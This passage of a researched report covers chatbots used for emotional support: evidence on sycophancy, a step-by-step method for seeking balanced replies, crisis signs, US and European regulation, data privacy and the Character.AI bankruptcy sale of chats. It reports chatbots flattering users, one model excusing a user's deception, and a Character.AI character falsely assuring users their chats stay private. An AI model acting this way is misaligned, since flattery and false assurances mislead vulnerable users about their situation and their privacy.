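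Some indirect evidence supports shorter sessions. One conversation with overit helped, longer access to Mindsurf brought no added benefit, and sycophancy in *FIGS* mostly appeared after the first reply. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to short and long sessions with the same chatbot. A strict cut-off could also leave someone alone at night when they feel worst, so a limit should include a way to reach a person.

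A chatbot could combine these features by asking questions first, checking for another point of view before giving an opinion, and then suggesting a break. Questions seem the best feature to start with, because users can also request them from any existing chatbot.

### Asking a chatbot to disagree

Users can't count on noticing when a chatbot is taking their side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeable and less agreeable chatbots as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The chatbots rarely told people outright that they were right. When a user described pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, one model excused the deception in language that sounds like analysis, writing of a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

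The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. This may work because these words often come before an objection in ordinary writing. A user can put the instruction in a message or in the chatbot's saved preferences.

The university's account doesn't report the size of the effect or whether people made better decisions afterwards. A more critical reply can also be wrong, especially if the user has left out something important. Models told to put accuracy first can become cold, as they did in *FIGS*, so a balanced request might be, "Be kind about how I feel, but tell me where my account may be unfair or incomplete."

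Asking in a new conversation may also help. Anthropic took real conversations with older models and had newer models continue them, to see whether they would correct earlier sycophancy. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, since the company had not selected them for bad replies. Still, a model treats earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. A new chat avoids this unless the memory feature brings back the old conversation.

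### A procedure for everyday problems

The following steps suit problems such as a quarrel, a worry about work or a decision that can wait. No trial has tested them together, and the evidence for individual steps varies.

1. Write first. Describe what happened and how it felt before opening the chatbot. *Inferred:* writing alone has small benefits, but researchers haven't tested whether it works better before a chat than after one.
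2. Ask for questions before opinions, for example "Ask me one question at a time and don't interpret my answers yet." *Partly tested,* with mixed results in the gratitude experiment.
3. Present the dispute without saying which side is yours. Give each person's actions and strongest reasons in similar detail. *Inferred:* this should give the chatbot less to agree with, though it may still guess who is writing.
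4. Ask for the strongest opposing view, and what missing fact would change the answer. *Professional advice, partly tested:* the American Psychological Association recommends asking AI to challenge one's thinking, and the "wait a minute" instruction made models more critical.
5. Delay any decision that is hard to undo. Wait at least until the next day before sending an angry message, and longer before resigning or ending a relationship. *Inferred:* a delay allows time for feelings to settle and for new facts to come up.
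6. Check with a person, preferably someone who knows the situation and is willing to disagree. Ask a clinician about symptoms or treatment. *Professional advice.*
7. Stop when use becomes compulsive. Signs include hiding it, losing sleep over it, preferring the chatbot to other people or being unable to make small decisions without it. *Professional advice,* except for the sign about small decisions, which is inferred.

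For the quarrel about their mother, the woman could write: "Two sisters disagree about visiting their mother. A drives two hours every other weekend. B lives nearby and takes her to most of her hospital appointments. B said that A visits only when it suits her, and A hung up. What might each of them be missing?" To write this fairly, she has to find out or remember what Nina does, which may help her more than the chatbot's reply.

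This method doesn't suit someone who is being threatened, controlled or hit. They should describe plainly what is happening, because balancing the two sides could hide the danger. No one should wait a day to leave a place where they are unsafe.

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association published its advice with a survey of 1,242 American psychologists, described in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated and 36% had noticed some dependence. Only about 6% of those invited completed the survey, and psychologists who had seen problems may have been more likely to respond. The results describe what clinicians come across, so they can't show how common these effects are among users.

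The APA considers AI useful for organising thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for appointments, but advises against relying on it for diagnosis, major life decisions or support in a crisis, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. The guide also recommends being suspicious if a chatbot suggests pulling away from other people, and checking questions for hidden assumptions, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. For example, "Why does Nina resent me?" assumes that she does, so a user could ask "What might Nina have meant?" instead.

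Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health*, which draws on advice from several professional bodies, doesn't recommend AI for emotional support at all. That is a cautious rule for students, but the trials offer some support for limited use by adults with mild problems. Someone who already sees a therapist can also show them the chats, so the therapist can correct bad advice and notice what the client finds easier to type than say.

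### When to turn to a person first

People shouldn't rely on a chatbot alone if they have thoughts of suicide or self-harm, an eating disorder, or current or past psychosis or mania. The same goes for anyone who is being abused, is thinking of stopping or changing a medicine, or has felt depressed or anxious for weeks in a way that disrupts work, sleep or eating. Teenagers also need an adult they can talk to. A chatbot may still help people in these situations write down symptoms or find a service, but another person should know what is happening.

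Some signs call for urgent help:

- a plan to die, steps to prepare for it, or a feeling of being unable to stay safe
- a serious injury or an overdose, even if the person feels well
- voices telling the person to hurt themselves or someone else
- several nights of very little sleep with unusual energy, a sense of being invincible or reckless spending
- a new, frightening belief, such as being followed, that the person feels they must act on
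- fainting, chest pain or confusion in someone who is eating very little or purging
- threats or violence from another person

If anyone is in immediate danger, someone should call the local emergency number. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 for suicidal thoughts or emotional distress, and Samaritans runs a helpline in the UK. A friend who notices these signs should stay with the person if it is safe and help make the call, since someone who is manic or delusional may not think anything is wrong.

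## What do the law and privacy rules protect?

American states license therapists, and federal law regulates software that companies sell as a treatment for illness. A general-purpose chatbot is often covered by neither, even when someone uses it as a therapist, because the rules depend mainly on what the maker offers.

### When does a chatbot count as treatment?

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims. If two chatbots give the employee with the silent manager the same reframe, the one whose maker advertises it as a treatment for anxiety disorders is a device, but the one sold for writing, coding and everyday questions generally isn't. The FDA also leaves alone most low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps for managing stress.

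Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that regulating by a developer's stated purpose doesn't suit chatbots. The research institute found that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever developers call them, and that many developers choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid the device rules. But regulating chatbots by how people use them would also be difficult. People confide in almost any program that answers, so every general-purpose chatbot might need approval as a medical device.

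Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot that gives advice is practising a profession without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued a large companion chatbot provider, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. It was the first state enforcement action of its kind, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*. If such claims succeed, older laws could apply to chatbots that newer laws don't cover.

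### What the states have done

Illinois has the strictest of the new laws. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows a person or company to offer or advertise therapy to the public, explicitly including therapy through online AI, only if a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

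The act also limits how licensed professionals may use AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or have therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

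It is unclear whether the act covers ChatGPT. It could, if comforting someone counts as providing a service that improves mental health. A narrower reading would exclude ChatGPT because OpenAI offers a general product and the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Fortune (2025) reported that Slingshot AI blocked users in Illinois from its therapy app, Ash, and complained in a message to them that the law had shut out such apps but did nothing about the unregulated chatbots it was aimed at.

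If the narrower reading is right, an Illinois therapist can't have a chatbot guide a client through reframing between sessions, even if the therapist checks every reply. That would be odd, since the client can do the same exercise at home with ChatGPT and nobody checking.

Other states chose different approaches. The table draws on the Illinois act and on *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey written for the app maker Veisund. It also includes details of the New York and California laws as passed in 2025. The last column is an interpretation, since courts have not yet settled most of these questions.

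| State and start date | Main rules | Enforcement | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; suppliers can't sell or share what users type, or use it to target advertising | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation | Only if a reasonable person would expect therapy from it |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Providers can't present AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to give mental health care | Public health division, up to $15,000 per violation | Mainly if the provider presents it as a therapist |
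| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they can't leave it to AI | Professional regulation department, up to $10,000 per violation | Unclear |
| New York, November 2025 | AI companions need a protocol for suicidal users and must disclose that they are AI | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Only if it is designed to simulate a relationship |
| California (SB 243), January 2026 | Similar to New York, with extra protection for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Probably, if it can meet social needs |
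| Rhode Island, June 2026 | Close to the Illinois law | No set fine | Unclear |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and individuals can sue | Only if someone advertises it this way |

In June 2026, Vermont also passed a ban on AI therapy that doesn't involve a licensed professional. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, so the state's main law on the subject is SB 243.

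New York and California define a companion chatbot differently, which could affect whether their laws cover ChatGPT. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot because it designed the chatbot for other purposes. California's law covers systems that give human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but this exemption may not apply to ChatGPT because many people also use it for companionship.

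By October 2026, Moen had found twelve companion chatbot laws in eleven states. Technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). If general-purpose assistants are exempt, the rules could fail to cover the chatbots that most people use for support.

Users may also not know which rules apply to them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the public often doesn't clearly understand the difference between companion and general-purpose chatbots. A woman who tells ChatGPT about her divorce every night may well think of it as a companion, however her state defines the term.

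Congress could override some of these laws. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would replace state rules on chatbots and other online safety issues. The California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026) argues that federal law should set a minimum standard and let states go further.

### What the FDA has and hasn't done

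The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members seemed shocked and at times lost for words at some of the agency's questions.

Public commenters were similarly divided. The law firm AGG read all 116 comments submitted by the deadline. Its *Paranoid Android* reports that clinicians generally opposed using AI in place of licensed professionals, partly because software can't meet duties such as reporting suspected abuse. Some developers wanted stricter rules for products that make clinical claims than for wellness tools. Other commenters thought AI could help people in areas with few therapists, if it had adequate safeguards.

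By late September 2026, the FDA had published no guidance on the subject and held no second meeting, according to Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026). None of the 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices was for a generative AI product that treats a mental health condition. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026, but the app isn't conversational AI.

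The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, confirmed in November 2026 that the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (GAO-27-109184) adds that two companies have advertised an FDA designation for faster review of a narrow medical use. The designation only affects how the agency handles an application and doesn't guarantee that the product will pass, though someone who sees it in an app store might mistake it for approval.

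The lack of authorisation means that the FDA has not weighed the benefits and risks of any chatbot that people now use for therapy. It doesn't prove that chatbots are ineffective, since a company can't get approval for a treatment it never submits.

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair business practices, whether or not the product involved is a medical device. In September 2025 it opened inquiries into seven companies, including the makers of ChatGPT and Grok, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025).

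### Europe and Britain

The European Union and Britain also base medical-device status on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a therapy app may need certification even if ChatGPT doesn't. Whether or not a product makes medical claims, the EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI and bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Showing that a chatbot exploited a user's situation would be harder than showing that it gave bad advice.

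Privacy law protects users more broadly in the EU and the UK, where the General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart treat health information as especially sensitive. Companies need a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent, and users can ask them to delete it, with some exceptions. These rules can therefore protect a diary entry about depression, even one typed into an ordinary chatbot.

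### Who can see what someone writes?

A paper diary may exist in a single copy, but text typed into a chatbot goes to the company's servers, where the company may store it, use it for training or show it to staff.

The main providers' policies differ, and they change often. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off. Anthropic asked Claude users to choose whether to allow training, and if they agreed, it could keep their data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. Google let human reviewers read some Gemini conversations and kept the reviewed ones for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history.

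All three companies also offered temporary chats (Claude's are called incognito chats), which stayed out of the user's history and which the companies said they would not use for training. But OpenAI could still keep the text for up to 30 days, and Google for up to 72 hours. Deleting an ordinary chat can't undo training that has already happened.

Courts can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. The order covered many consumer chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, even though those users had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats of this kind lasted until September.

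That November, the court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names helps protect privacy, but someone who knows the family may still recognize the writer from an entry about a sister, a mother's illness and a job in a small town.

Confidentiality limits what a therapist may tell others about conversations with a client, and privilege generally lets the client keep those conversations out of court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised this privilege for licensed psychotherapists in federal cases. Both protections have exceptions, for example when someone is in danger. The Illinois act restates the duty of confidentiality, but only for communications with a licensed professional.

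A chatbot has no licence, so users can't count on privilege. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with Nina later goes to court against her over who should manage their mother's affairs. Nina's lawyer could ask for the chats about their mother, including one in which the woman wished she could stop visiting. The judge might refuse because the request is too broad or the chat is irrelevant, but probably not because she was using the chatbot as a therapist. If she showed the chats to her real therapist, privilege might protect what the two of them said about the chats, but not necessarily the chatbot company's copy.

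HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, usually doesn't protect users either. It covers health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but generally not companies that offer chatbots directly to the public. Utah's ban on selling or sharing what users type gives some of this missing protection to users of mental health chatbots. As a result, a Utah resident may have stronger privacy rights with a small therapy app than with ChatGPT.

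Someone who wants to write about a sensitive subject can leave out names and workplaces, turn off training and use a temporary chat. These steps reduce the number of people likely to see the text, but none of them makes it legally privileged. It may be better to write the most private parts in a paper notebook instead.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows what can happen to stored conversations when a company fails. Users treated some of its characters as therapists. One such character had no power to keep conversations private, but in a test by two consumer groups it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

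The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and set out to sell its business, including chats from more than 21 million American accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and some users also had risk scores, which the company assigned after flagging them. Some chats covered self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

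On November 14, Character.AI chose a bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid in an auction of the platform and its chats. Smirks and Pangs, formed the day before, offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the company later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and that a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

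On November 23, 42 attorneys general from both parties objected. They cited the company's privacy policy, which had told users that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on to others. The attorneys general asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

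Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Many policies promise not to sell data in the ordinary course of business but allow its transfer when the whole company is sold. US bankruptcy law adds some protection when a company has promised not to pass on personal information. The sale must either be consistent with that promise or get the court's approval after a review by a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge. In Character.AI's case, the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider such a review, but the court had ordered one by the end of November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

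The auction changed the terms. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' accounts and chats with the platform, but not those of under-18s. The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, 2026, and Character.ai expected to complete them around December 31.

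Leaving out under-18s meets one of the states' main demands, but the data may still include a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. It may also include a 19-year-old who wrote most of their messages at 16, if "under-18" refers to a user's age now rather than when they wrote the messages. The states wanted to protect chats that people had written as minors, which would cover both cases.

For adults, much depends on the contract. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but that is not an enforceable duty to delete chats on request. The company also stresses that the buyer will run the platform and is not a data broker. Keeping the platform running benefits users who want to keep their characters and chat histories. But someone who told a "therapist" character about an eating disorder chose to trust one company, and may not want another to have the conversation.

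A privacy policy describes how a company handles data under its current terms and owners. Either can change during the decades that a diary entry may remain sensitive. This is true of any provider, including those that run general-purpose chatbots, which Character.AI is not, and it holds even if OpenAI and Google never go bankrupt.

### Do bans protect people or cut them off?

Therapists need a licence because patients can't easily judge whether treatment is competent, and supporters of bans start from this fact. The stated purpose of the Illinois act is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. GAO's experts warn that claims about therapeutic methods can lead users to think a chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's, and they think it is too early to replace a professional with any chatbot.

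Opponents point to people who have no professional to see and may have no alternative to a chatbot. According to *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025), more than a third of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, and one in four adults with a mental illness reports an unmet need for treatment. The American Psychological Association says the health system discourages providers from accepting insurance, so even a nearby therapist may be unaffordable.

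Both arguments have force, but if a ban on AI therapy stops purpose-built apps and leaves ChatGPT available, some users will switch to ChatGPT. Most of the trials with good results tested purpose-built chatbots, several with staff reviewing conversations. Such a ban could therefore push people towards the less tested option, but it could also protect them from untested apps marketed as therapists. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the blocked apps work.

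The number of people with no other help may also be smaller than opponents suggest. Very few of the English students who used chatbots for support relied on AI alone, and Americans in KFF's poll cited speed far more often than cost. But those few may have the most to lose. Women in the Mexican trial became more likely to attend therapy after getting the Mindsurf app, so a law that blocks such apps might reduce contact with therapists.

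Some proposals fall between a ban and no regulation. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wants federal oversight. She thinks chatbots based on science, built with experts and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but said in 2025 that these weren't on the market, according to The Star. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and still fails to protect children.

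Utah's law is closest to this middle position. It allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are chatbots and protects what users type. A company that files a safety policy gains a legal defence. The law preserves access, but its disclosure and privacy rules don't require companies to test in a trial whether a chatbot helps, so users have to find that out for themselves.

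Researchers could test which approach works better by comparing therapy visits, emergency visits for self-harm and the use of different chatbots in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. A fall in therapy app use alone would not show that the ban had succeeded, because people might have moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or stopped looking for help.
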